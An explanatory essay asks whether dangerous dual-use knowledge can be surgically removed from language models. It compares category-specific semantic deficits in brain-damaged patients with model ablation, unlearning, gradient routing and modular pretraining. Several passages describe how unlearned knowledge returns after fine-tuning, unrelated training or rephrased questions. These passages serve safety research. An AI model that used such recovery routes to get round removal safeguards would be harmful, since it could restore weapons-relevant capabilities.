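# Can dangerous knowledge be cut out of a language model? Evidence from category-specific brain damage and from interpretability

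## The argument from brain damage to language models

Semantic memory is general knowledge of facts, words and objects, such as what a parrot is or what a compass is for, rather than memory of events in one's own life. After some kinds of brain damage, a person loses most of what they knew about one category, such as animals, but keeps most of what they knew about another, such as tools. Neuropsychologists call this a category-specific deficit. It suggests that the brain stores different kinds of knowledge in different places. If large language models do the same, a developer might be able to remove the knowledge that helps someone make a biological weapon and leave the rest intact.

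One of the best-known patients is J.B.R., a 23-year-old electronics student who fell ill in January 1980 with herpes encephalitis, a viral infection that often damages the temporal lobes at the sides of the brain. Warrington and Shallice (1984), in *Category Specific Semantic Impairments*, asked him to define words. A compass was "tools for telling direction you are going", and a briefcase was a "small case used by students to carry papers". For "parrot" he answered "don't know", and he defined "daffodil" only as "plant". He adequately defined 79% of the names of objects but 8% of the names of animals and plants, although the words in the two lists were equally common. His scores on intelligence tests were average.

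AI developers would like to deliberately give their models a deficit like J.B.R.'s, but for dual-use knowledge, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Virology, for example, helps researchers design vaccines but could also help someone design a pathogen. The goals in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* are to limit such capabilities "in as surgical a way as possible", keep them available to trusted users, and leave the model's performance on every other task unchanged. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now relies on training them to refuse harmful requests and on classifiers that screen their inputs and outputs. Both safeguards leave the knowledge in the model, where a determined attacker may still reach it.

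Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. These results are very different, but a model that has knowledge about viruses and doesn't show it can look the same in a quick test as a model that has none.

### How a language model works

A language model predicts text. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The model's weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does, and a large model has many billions of them. All of the model's knowledge is encoded in its weights.

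Almost all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer, also called a block, has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens: in "the parrot opened its beak", it lets the numbers for "its" take in something from "parrot". Several attention heads do this side by side, each with its own weights. The feed-forward layer, or MLP, then works on each token separately, and researchers often credit it with storing facts. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) offers a simple picture of how it might do so. Each unit in the layer has a key *k* and a value *v*, both lists of numbers. The layer compares the incoming list *x* with every key, gets a coefficient *m* for each that reflects how well they match, and adds up the values in proportion:

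output = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*v*ₙ

A unit whose key matches text about the capital of France and whose value makes "Paris" more likely would then store one fact. Real models may not keep each fact in a single unit like this.

Nobody writes the weights by hand. They start out random, and gradient descent adjusts them. The model reads a piece of real text and gives some probability *p* to the token that in fact comes next. Its error, or loss, is *L* = −log *p*, which is large when the model found the right token unlikely. The training program works out, for each weight *w*, how a tiny change in *w* would change the loss (the gradient, ∂*L*/∂*w*), and then moves the weight a small step η in the direction that lowers it:

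*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Training adjusts a language model's weights over an enormous amount of text, using a rule that does not take subject matter into account. A sentence about viruses changes weights all over the network, wherever a change would improve the model's predictions, and a sentence about cooking then changes many of the same weights. This is why Anthropic describes knowledge in an ordinary model as diffusing across the whole network.

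Neuropsychologists call damage to part of a brain a lesion, and AI researchers have borrowed the word for deliberate damage to part of a network. They usually damage it by ablation, setting chosen weights or units to zero, and then see what the model can no longer do.

### Localized, distributed, separable, redundant

Knowledge is *localized* if a small, identifiable part of the system holds it. It is *distributed* if many parts hold it jointly and each part also helps hold other knowledge. It is *separable* if someone can remove it without damaging other knowledge, and *redundant* if the system can reach it by more than one route, so that blocking one route does not remove it.

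A toy network with three units, A, B and C, can show how these differ. The network stores information about parrots and hammers, and a later layer identifies the topic from the units' activity. Someone tries to remove the information about parrots by setting unit A to zero.

| Activity for parrots | Activity for hammers | Result of setting A to zero | Knowledge of parrots is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | B = 1 | Parrots go, hammers stay | localized and separable |
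| A = 1 | A = 1, B = 1 | Parrots go, hammers lose half their signal | localized, not separable |
| A = 1, B = 1 | A = 1, B = −1 | Both lose half their signal | distributed |
| A = 1, C = 1 (either is enough) | B = 1 | Parrots survive through C | redundant |

Parrots can still be removed in the distributed case by subtracting the average of A and B from each, instead of silencing a unit. The parrot pattern (1, 1) becomes (0, 0), while the hammer pattern (1, −1) does not change, since its average is zero. The subtraction removes only parrots, even though no single unit held them, because the two patterns are at right angles to each other. If the hammer pattern had been (1, 0.5), which is not at right angles to the parrot pattern, the same subtraction would have left (0.25, −0.25), about a third of its original strength.

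Such patterns across units are called directions. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review evidence that language models represent many concepts as directions. Their main example is a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers raised its activation to ten times the normal maximum, the model said it was the bridge. So whether researchers can find a single place where a model holds something does not settle whether they can remove it safely.

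### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument from patients like J.B.R. to safer language models goes as follows.

1. Brain damage can remove one category of knowledge and spare others.
2. This shows that the brain stores knowledge by category in separate places.
3. Language models organize knowledge in a similar way.
4. Dangerous knowledge is a category of that kind.
5. What a system stores separately, someone can remove cleanly, and it stays removed.

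Therefore a developer can cut dangerous knowledge out of a language model and keep the rest.

Premise 1, the claim about patients, is well supported. In *Concepts and Categories*, Mahon and Caramazza count more than a hundred reported cases, most of them patients who did worse on living things. They report that in the clearest cases the gap remains when testers match their materials for how rare the names are, how complicated the pictures are and how familiar the things are. If matching closed the gap, the premise would fall, because animals might simply be harder to test. Some pairs of patients also show opposite deficits on the same materials. This pattern, called a double dissociation, is hard to explain by difficulty, since the same items cannot be both the easier and the harder ones. It is less certain how closely the losses follow category boundaries, since J.B.R. also did badly on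 musical instruments and precious stones.

The step to premise 2 is an inference from what patients can't do to how a healthy brain stores knowledge, and it is much easier to dispute. Mahon and Caramazza sort the theories into two families. In one, different categories depend on different brain tissue. In the other, there are no separate regions, and damage affects members of a category together because they share features that tend to occur together. Even within the first family, Warrington and Shallice thought that the brain divides knowledge by kind of information, such as how things look or what they are for, and that losing visual knowledge affects animals most. On that view, different kinds of information would have separate regions, but animals would not have a region of their own. Premise 2 would gain support if damage to the same region consistently impaired every kind of knowledge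 about the same category across patients. A system that had no separate stores but still broke down selectively would count against it. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) cites a partial precedent, 1993 work in which Plaut and Shallice damaged small neural networks and got opposite deficits without separate modules.

For premise 3, the best evidence would be an ablation that wiped out a model's virology and left its cooking, history and grammar intact. Bad signs would be damage that hurt every subject a little, or damage that did nothing because other parts of the network made up for it. Several groups lesioned language models in 2026, but they compared the results with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, and their findings pull in different directions:

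- In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), researchers disturbed a model that handles both pictures and text. Disturbances in different regions gave different kinds of naming error, and some matched the full error profile of an individual stroke survivor. One kind of error, a wrong word that sounds like the right one, was much rarer in the model than in the patients who make it most.
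- Roll and colleagues zeroed parts of five models with about a billion weights each and scored 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia. Every symptom they looked for turned up, but in proportions largely unlike those of patients. In a model with seven billion weights, ablating a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, which is what redundancy would look like.
- For *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers searched for small sets of attention heads whose removal made a model speak like a patient. They succeeded in 38 of 42 settings. The sets for different types of aphasia overlapped heavily, however.

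The overlap is a problem for anyone hoping to cut knowledge out of a model. It resembles the second row of the table, where a small cut has a specific effect but also harms neighbouring functions. Aphasia, however, affects grammar, fluency and word-finding. A model could mix these together and keep virology separate, or the reverse, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about premise 3.

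Premise 4 changes the meaning of "category". Animals are grouped by what they are and share many properties, whereas dangerous facts are grouped by what someone could do with them. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) notes that the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with that needed to develop biological weapons. The premise would be more plausible if experts could list things that a weapon-maker needs to know and a vaccine researcher does not, and if a model could lose that knowledge without getting worse at ordinary biology. If removing it always made the model worse at ordinary biology, the premise would be false for biology, even if it held for other fields. Anthropic concedes that some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

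Premise 5 claims both that the knowledge can be removed cleanly and that it stays removed. Brain damage offers little evidence on the second claim, because no adversary was trying to recover the knowledge J.B.R. had lost. Researchers check for clean removal by testing the model on a forget set, where it should get worse, and a retain set, where it should not. They check that the knowledge stays removed by trying to bring it back. Roland and colleagues train each altered model further on 512 passages from the forbidden subject, about half a million tokens, and measure how much of the ability returns. A fast return suggests that the knowledge was never removed. Unlearning has a poor record on this test. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) lists studies in which supposedly erased information came back after training meant to recover it, after harmless training on unrelated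 tasks, or when someone just rephrased the question.

Whether knowledge "stays removed" should be judged against a model that never saw the relevant text, because any model can learn a subject it never knew. Even that model offers limited protection once an attacker has its weights. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that, in protein models, leaving hazardous data out of training was effective and selective but did not necessarily hold up against further training. The practical question is how much data and computing it takes to put the knowledge back.

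### Why the conclusion does not depend on the brain

Premises 1 to 3 give a reason to expect separate stores of knowledge in a language model. If any of these premises is false, that reason fails, but the stores might still exist. Researchers have better ways to find out than studying J.B.R.'s case.

Researchers can record the response of every neuron in an artificial network to as many stimuli as they like. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists this first among the advantages over brain research. Beckmann and Queloz add that researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate a model's training history as well as its inner workings. A neuropsychologist has to work with whatever damage an infection or a stroke leaves. J.B.R.'s damage extended across both temporal lobes, and no one could reverse it or try a smaller lesion in the same brain. With a model, a researcher can zero one attention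 head, run ten thousand questions, restore the head and repeat the test on the next one. The way to find out whether virology is separable in a given model is therefore to test that model.

Developers can also build the separation in by modifying the update rule above, which lets every text change every weight. Shilov and colleagues use a form of gradient routing, in which they reserve a small share of the weights for the subject they want to be able to remove. When the model trains on text labelled as being on that subject, they set the gradient to zero for all the other weights, so that only the reserved weights change. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. Roland and colleagues use a looser version, with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. In their experiments, deleting a module reduced the model's ability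 in its subject about as much as never training on that subject's texts. Their largest model had five billion weights. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its products.

Premise 3 matters much less in a model like this, because its designers gave the subject its own place, regardless of how the human brain stores knowledge of animals and tools. Premises 4 and 5 are still just as necessary. Someone has to decide which texts count as dangerous virology, and the rest of the network still learns from ordinary biology, which may be enough for it to learn some of what the module was meant to hold.

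## Category-specific deficits: what patients lost and kept

The evidence for premise 1 comes from case studies, in which neuropsychologists test one patient at length and compare the patient's scores across categories. J.B.R. was one of four patients in Warrington and Shallice's paper, and the other three make it harder to attribute his scores to chance or to his particular history.

### Four survivors of encephalitis

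S.B.Y. was a 48-year-old naval officer, and K.B. and I.N.G. were housewives aged 60 and 44. Like J.B.R., they had partly recovered from herpes encephalitis, and scans showed damage mainly in both temporal lobes. All four also had severe amnesia and scored at chance on a test of memory for faces, so none had lost only their knowledge of living things.

J.B.R. and S.B.Y. still spoke fluently, so they could describe pictures and define words. Three judges marked each answer, accepting any reasonable sign that the patient had the core idea but giving no credit for a bare category such as "an animal". The main test used 96 coloured pictures, half of animals and plants and half of objects. J.B.R. identified 90% of the objects and 6% of the living things. S.B.Y. identified 75% of the objects and none of the living things. J.B.R. also defined a different set of 80 words twice in one day, getting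 85% of the objects right the first time and 75% the second, compared with 15% and 10% of the living things.

The patient S.B.Y. defined a submarine as a "ship that goes underneath sea", but a wasp as a "bird that flies" and holly as "what you drink". He could still define difficult words such as "malice" ("to show bad will against somebody"). Among less common words, he defined 94% of the abstract ones but only 50% of the concrete ones.

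K.B. and I.N.G. spoke too little to define words, so Warrington and Shallice said a word aloud and asked them to pick the matching picture from five in the same category. Guessing would give a score of 20%. J.B.R. also took this test in February 1983, three years after he fell ill. S.B.Y.'s scores in the table come from a separate test with 100 line drawings.

| Patient | Task | Animals | Foods | Objects |
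|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.B.R. | Choose the named picture from five | 67% | 60% | 98% |
| K.B. | Choose the named picture from five | 45% | 55% | 85% |
| I.N.G. | Choose the named picture from five | 80% | 85% | 97% |
| S.B.Y. | Name or describe a picture | 13% | 25% | 60% |
| S.B.Y. | Define a spoken name | 10% | 25% | 65% |

All four patients did worse on animals and foods than on objects, though I.N.G.'s gap was much smaller than the others'. J.B.R. scored 67% on animals, far above the 8% he scored when he had to define the names of living things. He may have recovered a little between the tests, and the animals in the later one came from books for young children. It also takes less knowledge to pick a parrot out of five animals than to explain what a parrot is, so a researcher who had only his definitions would have underestimated what he still knew.

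The patients were also impaired on the "spared" category. J.B.R. identified 68% of 40 simple drawings, mostly of objects, and S.B.Y. identified about half. An ordinary adult would identify nearly all of them. In this literature, "spared" means that patients did much better on that category than on the other, though often still well below normal. This matters for the comparison with AI because a developer would not call the removal of virology from a model clean if the model also lost a fifth of its chemistry.

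It is also hard to tell whether the patients had lost the knowledge or just could not retrieve it. Warrington and Shallice reasoned that a patient who fails on the same items every time has probably lost the knowledge, whereas failures on different items each time suggest trouble retrieving it. J.B.R. and S.B.Y. were consistent when they saw the same pictures twice, but this test worked only for objects, because the two men got so few living things right that there was almost no variation to measure.

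### The opposite pattern

In 1983, Warrington and McCarthy described V.E.R., a patient who had trouble understanding the names of objects but still understood the names of animals, plants and foods. This case suggests that knowledge of living things is not simply more fragile than knowledge of objects. In 1987 they argued that knowledge of body parts tends to be lost or spared along with knowledge of objects. *Neuropsychological evidence for the temporal dynamics of category-specific naming* (Panis, Torfs and colleagues, 2017) reports that patients who are worse on living things typically have damage towards the front and underside of both temporal lobes, while those who are worse on man-made things typically have damage in the frontal and parietal areas of the left hemisphere.

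V.E.R.'s pattern is the rarer one among published cases. Capitani and colleagues reviewed these cases in 2003 and found 79 with enough data for their purposes. In 61 the patient did worse on biological things, and in 18 on artifacts. Researchers write up the patients who strike them as unusual, so this ratio of about three to one does not measure how common each deficit is among people with brain damage. Warrington and Shallice, for example, chose their four patients because clinicians had already noticed that these patients struggled with living things.

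Capitani and colleagues also concluded that fewer than half of the reported cases provided data that can be interpreted statistically and theoretically. This is a good reason to distrust any theory that relies on one obscure patient. It weakens premise 1 less, because that premise claims only that brain damage *can* remove one category and spare others. A few sound cases in each direction are enough to support that claim, even if many other cases are weak.

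### Animals, plants and people

Later researchers found patients whose losses were narrower than "living things". Mahon and Caramazza describe two, E.W. and K.C., who had trouble naming animals but did better with objects and with fruit and vegetables. Hart and colleagues in 1985, and Samson and Pillon in 2003, reported patients with a selective deficit for fruit and vegetables. So brain damage can affect knowledge of animals and knowledge of edible plants separately, although J.B.R. lost both.

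Another patient, A.P.A., had severe difficulty naming famous people because A.P.A. had lost knowledge about who they were. Miceli and colleagues, who reported the case in 2000, found that the difficulty was not due to prosopagnosia, an inability to recognize faces.

E.W.'s case became important in the debate over what causes these deficits. In *Domain-Specific Knowledge Systems in the Brain*, Caramazza and Shelton (1998) used a new case of this kind to argue that some deficits are "truly categorical", rather than a side effect of losing something else, such as visual information. Whether the deficit exists doesn't depend on whether they were right about its cause.

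### Why the loss is one of knowledge

To name a picture of a whale, a person has to see the picture properly, recognize the shape, know what the animal is, find the word and say it. Damage to any of these abilities could stop a patient from naming the whale, but only losing the knowledge of what the animal is would be a loss of semantic memory.

Researchers therefore asked E.W. and K.C. yes-or-no questions such as "Does a whale have legs?" and "Are dogs domestic animals?", which can be answered without looking at a picture or recalling the animal's name. Both patients did badly on questions about animals but as well as healthy people on the same types of question about other things, so they could hear, follow and answer questions. Naming a whale and answering a question about its legs have little in common except that both require knowledge of whales. A person might answer the question about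 legs by picturing a whale, but could not tell that dogs are domestic by picturing one.

To check whether J.B.R. was just bad at describing food, Warrington and Shallice showed him real items, including a banana and spaghetti, and asked him to mime what one does with them. He correctly mimed 20% of the foods and 65% of the objects. K.B. and I.N.G. took a picture-choice test that required no speech, so their results also suggest more than a problem with describing things.

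Some patients have a visual problem as well as a loss of knowledge. E.W. could not reliably tell pictures of real animals from pictures of invented ones, but could make this distinction for things other than animals. K.C. did fairly well on the same test, even for animals that K.C. could not name, which suggests that a damaged store of animal shapes does not explain every patient's loss of animal knowledge.

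### Are animals just harder?

The most serious objection to these studies is that the items may not be equally difficult. Funnell and Sheridan (1992) and Stewart and colleagues (1992) warned that animals and objects picked more or less at random may differ in familiarity, word frequency and visual complexity. A patient with a mild loss of knowledge of every kind would then do worse on the harder set and appear to have a category-specific deficit.

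Warrington and Shallice had matched their words for frequency, but equally frequent words can differ in familiarity. In the word count they used, "wallet" scores 13 and "rhino" 14, though most people handle a wallet every day and rarely see a rhino.

They already had a partial answer to this. The 100 drawings they showed S.B.Y. came with published familiarity ratings, and when they adjusted for these ratings statistically, he still did better on objects. Food is a better test, because people in a small side experiment rated the foods as more familiar than other things whose names were equally common, yet all four patients did badly on foods. K.B., a housewife who had presumably handled food daily for decades, scored 55% on foods and 85% on objects.

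A patient's background could still affect the results. J.B.R. had studied electronics, and perhaps electronics students know much more about tools than about flowers. So the researchers gave 312 words from 26 categories to J.B.R. and to a healthy man of about the same age and occupation. The healthy man could define only 7 of the 12 flowers, along with 8 trees, 9 fruits and 11 vegetables. J.B.R. scored zero in all four categories. Laiacona and colleagues have since shown that men and women differ in which things are familiar to them, which is another reason to compare each patient with similar healthy people.

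Matching can never be complete, though, because the next study may find a variable that nobody had thought to match. Adorni and Proverbio (2009), in *New insights into name category-related effects*, tested healthy readers with 50 animal words and 50 plant words matched for length, frequency, familiarity and ease of imagining. They mixed these with made-up words and asked people to say which were real. The 12 participants with usable data were still more accurate with the animal words, and their brain responses to the two kinds of word diverged after about 200 milliseconds. This could be a genuine effect of category, but Adorni and Proverbio note that it could also arise because people learn some words earlier in life than others.

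This is why double dissociations on the same materials are such strong evidence. V.E.R. and J.B.R. had opposite deficits, but they were tested on different word lists, which could account for part of the contrast. In 1991 Hillis and Caramazza reported opposite deficits in patients who had taken the same test, so no fixed property of the items, even one the researchers overlooked, can explain the contrast. Some items could still be easier for one patient than for the other, as tools might be for a mechanic, but to explain the results, such differences would have to produce a large gap in each direction.

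Vision may still explain part of the effect in some patients. Marques, Raposo and Almeida note that several researchers attribute at least some of it to processing that happens before the brain reaches an object's meaning. Animals tend to look alike. A horse, a donkey and a deer have the same parts in the same arrangement, while a kettle and a ladder do not. A person whose brain stores shapes less precisely might therefore confuse animals more often than tools, even if their other knowledge was intact.

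Panis and colleagues tested a version of this idea on G.A., a former professional musician who had caught herpes encephalitis in 1990 and was much worse with natural things than with man-made ones. They showed him broken outlines of objects, starting with 10% of the contour and adding more in ten steps until he named the object or the outline was complete. Earlier work had found that healthy people are often quicker with man-made things when a drawing is complete, but quicker with natural things when it is fragmented. One explanation is that a rough idea of the animal helps the brain piece the fragments together, and that the similarity between animals causes difficulty only later, when the brain has to identify which one it is. If G.A. had lost his stored shapes, he should have lost most of the advantage for natural things in fragmented drawings.

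G.A. failed to name the object on 43% of trials, even when he was shown the whole outline. The timing of his answers fitted the view that poor communication between earlier and later stages of vision can cause a category-specific deficit. This plausibly explains his trouble with pictures, but it is a poor explanation for E.W., who was asked about a whale's legs without a picture, or for J.B.R., who failed just as badly on spoken words as on pictures.

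### How fine the categories are

J.B.R.'s scores on the 26 categories were sharply divided. He averaged over 80% in his ten best categories and under 10% in his ten worst, with few categories in between. A statistical test confirmed that the scores fell into separate clusters rather than around one average. The clusters did not match the distinction between living and nonliving things. He defined 10 of 12 body parts, but only 2 of 12 kinds of cloth and 1 of 12 diseases. Although he is the most famous case of lost animal knowledge, he did far worse on vegetables than on animals in this test. He defined 6 of the 12 animals, most of them presumably common ones, which was not significantly below what the frequency of the words would predict.

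J.P., another survivor of herpes encephalitis, had a different mix of deficits. Siri, Kensinger and colleagues found in *Questioning the living/nonliving dichotomy* that he had severe difficulty with fruit, vegetables and musical instruments. He did better with animals and birds, though not consistently. J.B.R. also had trouble with musical instruments, but other patients have lost knowledge of living things and kept knowledge of instruments. Knowledge of body parts and knowledge of objects can also be affected separately. Some of the odd combinations may therefore depend on how far the damage spread in each patient.

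After discarding the weak cases, Capitani and colleagues accepted only three categories: animals, fruit and vegetables, and artifacts. A.P.A.'s case suggests adding people. All of these are very broad. A model that had lost dangerous virology but kept the rest of biology would be more like a patient who forgot venomous snakes but remembered every other snake, and no category on the list is that narrow.

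Even within an affected category, patients rarely lose everything. They often know that a picture of a dog shows an animal, but not which animal. In the main test, J.B.R. could say what general kind of thing 90% of the living things were, and S.B.Y. could for 75%, although they could define hardly any of them. J.B.R. still knew that a daffodil was a plant, and S.B.Y. knew that a duck was an animal. They had mostly lost the detail that distinguishes one animal or plant from another. Mahon and Caramazza mention one patient who found the general kind harder than the specific item, but that patient had this problem in every category.

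## Three explanations of category-specific deficits

According to Premise 2, losses like J.B.R.'s show that the brain stores different categories of knowledge in separate places. Neuropsychologists have three main explanations for these losses, and only one fits the premise well.

Mahon and Caramazza describe two families of theory, using a division that Caramazza drew in 1998. One ties categories to different brain tissue and includes the sensory/functional theory and the domain-specific hypothesis, which differ on what the tissue specializes in. The other consists of the correlated-structure theories, in which no tissue specializes in any category.

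### Kinds of information instead of kinds of thing

The sensory/functional theory began with odd combinations in patients' scores, such as J.B.R.'s trouble with precious stones as well as animals and plants. Warrington and her colleagues reasoned that people tell animals, plants and gems apart mainly by how they look, but man-made objects mainly by what they are for. For example, a leopard differs from a lion in its coat, while a desk differs from other furniture in its use. If the brain stores visual and functional knowledge separately, damage to the visual store will mostly affect knowledge of animals, plants and gems.

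Beauvois had already proposed separate stores to explain optic aphasia, in which people cannot name an object by sight but can name it by touch. Some of them can show how to use the object when they see it, so they must have recognized it.

Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, first checked whether visual information matters more for living things. They gave 42 students dictionary definitions of the items in one of Warrington and Shallice's tests. Half underlined words about how each item looks, and the other half underlined words about what it does or is for. The definitions of living things had an average of 2.68 visual descriptions and 0.35 functional ones, a ratio of 7.7 to 1. For nonliving things the averages were 1.57 and 1.11, or 1.4 to 1. Visual information did matter more for living things, but even nonliving things had more visual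 than functional descriptions, which the simple version of the theory does not predict.

They then built a small neural network with roughly these proportions. It had 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 for meaning, of which 60 represented visual knowledge and 20 functional knowledge. The name and picture units were connected only through the meaning units. The network learned ten living and ten nonliving things, each a random pattern of +1s and −1s. A living thing used about 16 visual and 2 functional units on average, and a nonliving thing about 9 visual and 7 functional. No part of the network was reserved for either category.

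When the network received a picture, each unit added up the activity of the units connected to it, weighted by the strength of the connections, and changed its own activity accordingly. The units did this ten times, by which point the pattern of activity had usually settled. Training adjusted the connections until the network gave the right name for every picture and the right picture for every name. Farah and McClelland then destroyed meaning units at random and tested the network again. They counted an answer as correct if it was closer to the right pattern than to any of the other 19.

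| Meaning units destroyed | Living things correct | Nonliving things correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 40% of visual units | 86% | 91% |
| 80% of visual units | 22% | 80% |
| 99% of visual units | 5% | 73% |
| 40% of functional units | 100% | 93% |
| 80% of functional units | 100% | 87% |
| 99% of functional units | 100% | 73% |

With nearly all its visual units removed, the network scored 5% on living things, which is chance level. Removing functional units affected its performance only on nonliving things. A network without separate stores for each category can therefore produce a double dissociation. Four variants of the network showed the same pattern, including one with equal numbers of visual and functional units.

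The theory also had to explain why patients who have trouble identifying animals lose more than knowledge of how animals look. One patient, described by Silveri and Gainotti in 1988, could identify only 58% of animals from easy clues that did not mention appearance, such as "king of the jungle" for a lion. Farah and McClelland's network showed a similar deficit because its units depend on one another to stay active. About 88% of the meaning units for a living thing were visual, compared with 58% for a nonliving thing, so without the visual units, the few functional units for a living thing got too little support to reach their proper values. When Farah and McClelland destroyed 99% of the visual units and left every functional unit intact, the functional pattern's match to the original (where 1 is perfect) was 0.81 for nonliving things and 0.65 for living things.

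Mahon and Caramazza draw three predictions from this network and cite patients who contradict each one. One prediction is that no patient should lose knowledge of one kind of living thing and keep knowledge of another, because all living things in the network depend mainly on visual units. But E.W. and K.C. lost knowledge of animals and kept knowledge of fruit and vegetables, and other patients had the opposite pattern.

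Patients who lose knowledge of living things should also lose more visual than functional knowledge about them, as the network did. This prediction is the most disputed of the three. E.W. and several other patients did badly on both kinds of knowledge. *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization* (Gainotti, 2015) lists several closely studied patients who did lose more visual knowledge, though critics have questioned the methods of some of these studies. Functional knowledge of animals is also hard to test fairly, because wild animals have no obvious function.

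Finally, anyone who loses a lot of visual knowledge should do worse on living things than on nonliving ones. In 1998 Lambon Ralph and colleagues described a patient who had lost more visual than functional knowledge but was, if anything, worse on nonliving things. The network cannot reproduce this pattern, because severe damage to its visual units always affects living things more.

Adding more kinds of information could save the theory. Warrington and McCarthy suggested in 1987 that colour matters more for fruit and vegetables than for animals, which could explain why patients can lose knowledge of one group and keep knowledge of the other. In 2003 Cree and McRae asked healthy people to list the features of many things and sorted the answers into nine types: colour, visual parts and surfaces, visual motion, smell, sound, touch, taste, function and general facts. Animals scored high on motion,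 nonliving things on function, and fruit and vegetables on colour and taste.

The nine types separate the broad categories well, but most patients can still tell those categories apart. They struggle to tell one animal from another, and Cree and McRae did not show that people use the nine types to do that. Evidence from patients also contradicts the proposed link between colour knowledge and fruit and vegetables. Samson and Pillon's patient lost knowledge of fruit and vegetables without an especially large loss of colour knowledge, and other patients lost colour knowledge without doing especially badly on fruit and vegetables.

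If the sensory/functional theory is right, removing a category means destroying a kind of information that other categories also depend on. When the network was damaged enough to reduce its performance on living things to chance, it also lost 27% of the nonliving things, yet it kept some functional knowledge of living things.

### Categories shaped by evolution

Caramazza and Shelton proposed instead that the brain divides knowledge by category. According to their domain-specific hypothesis, natural selection produced specialized circuits for a few categories that mattered for survival: animals (potential predators), plants (potential food), other people, and possibly tools. Damage to one of these circuits would affect everything a person knew about that category, including what its members look like and what they do. This fits E.W. and the short list of categories that patients lose.

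If the circuits are innate, damage very early in life should also be able to cause a category-specific deficit. In 2003, Farah and Rabinowitz described Adam, who had a stroke when he was one day old. At 16, he had normal knowledge of nonliving things but had never acquired normal knowledge of living things, whether about their appearance or anything else. The rest of his brain had apparently not been able to take over the role of the damaged areas.

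Adam is only one patient, and early damage often has broader effects. Liu and Behrmann (2017) reviewed 46 patients whose visual cortex was damaged or operated on early in life. Damage to the underside of the visual cortex affected more than one type of recognition (faces, objects or words), and most of the children recovered little over time. The review covers visual recognition, so it doesn't directly contradict Adam's case, but it doesn't clearly support independent modules either. The limited recovery also counts against the idea that any part of the young cortex can learn any job.

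The location of patients' brain damage gives the hypothesis some support. In 1996 Hanna Damasio and colleagues found that patients who had trouble naming famous people tended to have damage at the tip of the left temporal lobe. Trouble naming animals went with damage a little further back, on the underside of the lobe, and trouble naming tools with damage further back still and towards the side. Later studies confirmed the sites for animals and tools. But some researchers think the order reflects how fine a distinction each task requires, since naming a famous person means telling one face from thousands of similar ones, while few other things look like a hammer.

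Brain imaging shows that the healthy brain also responds differently to different categories. *A unified model of human semantic knowledge and its disorders* (Chen, Lambon Ralph and Rogers, 2017) combined results from 49 papers in which people saw pictures or words for animals or man-made things. Man-made things produced more activity in the left parietal lobe, the back of the middle temporal gyrus and the inner part of the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain. Animals produced more activity in the outer part of the fusiform gyrus (statistically reliable only on the right) and in a nearby visual area. These differences are hard to reconcile with any theory in which no tissue favours any category.

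But a region can be active without being necessary. Areas that guide grasping become active when people just look at tools, and supporters of the sensory/functional theory took this as evidence that people understand tools through their use. Yet some patients with apraxia, who can no longer use objects properly, can still name them. One patient, W.C., could no longer match pictures of objects by how people handle them but could still match them by what they are for.

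### People blind from birth

Moss and Tyler (2003) complained that the domain-specific hypothesis was so vague that it could explain almost any result. Mahon and Caramazza (2003), in *There are facts…and then there are facts*, replied with a falsifiable prediction. If category-specific organization is innate, people blind from birth should have the same organization in their higher visual areas as sighted people.

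Much of the later evidence supports them. In *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues (2020) played sounds from eight categories to sighted people and people blind from an early age. Activity on the underside of the visual cortex distinguished the categories in both groups, more reliably in the blind group. The pattern partly resembled the one that pictures produced in sighted people. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind people's brains also respond selectively to animal concepts. In blind and sighted people, this response overlapped an area in the precuneus, on the inner surface of the brain, that responds preferentially to people.

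These results show that the organization does not require vision, which is a serious problem for theories that explain it by how things look. They don't show that it is innate, because blind people still learn about animals and tools from sounds, touch and conversation. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* also found similar activity in blind and sighted people for concepts of light events, which are purely visual. Blind people must have learned most of what they know about light events from language, and nobody has proposed an evolved circuit for these concepts.

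Chen and colleagues showed how learning could produce much of the same organization. They measured the pathways between the relevant brain regions in 24 people and built a neural network with the same layout. The layout was fixed, but the network started with no knowledge of animals or tools. They trained it on 24 animals and 24 tools, using the same learning rule throughout. Regions with strong links to the layers for action came to respond more to tools, and the other category preferences from the imaging studies appeared too. When they trained copies without visual information, the preferences for tools remained, but the preference for animals in the outer fusiform gyrus disappeared, as it did in the studies of blind people they cite.

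Blindness may also have changed a blind person's visual cortex. *Impact of blindness onset on the representation of sound categories* found that the visual cortex encoded human voices more strongly in blind people than in sighted people, whether they went blind early or late in life. At least in those who went blind late, this must be a change from how their brains worked before.

Evidence from faces and words also supports both genetic and learned origins. In a 2007 study by Polk and colleagues, brain responses to faces and places were more alike in identical twins than in fraternal twins, which suggests that genes affect them. Responses to written words did not show this difference. Yet sighted readers have an area that responds selectively to written words, even though writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a circuit for it. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a review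 of how such areas develop, notes that newborn macaques have no face areas and need to see faces to develop them. It attributes the areas to a general-purpose architecture that organizes itself through experience.

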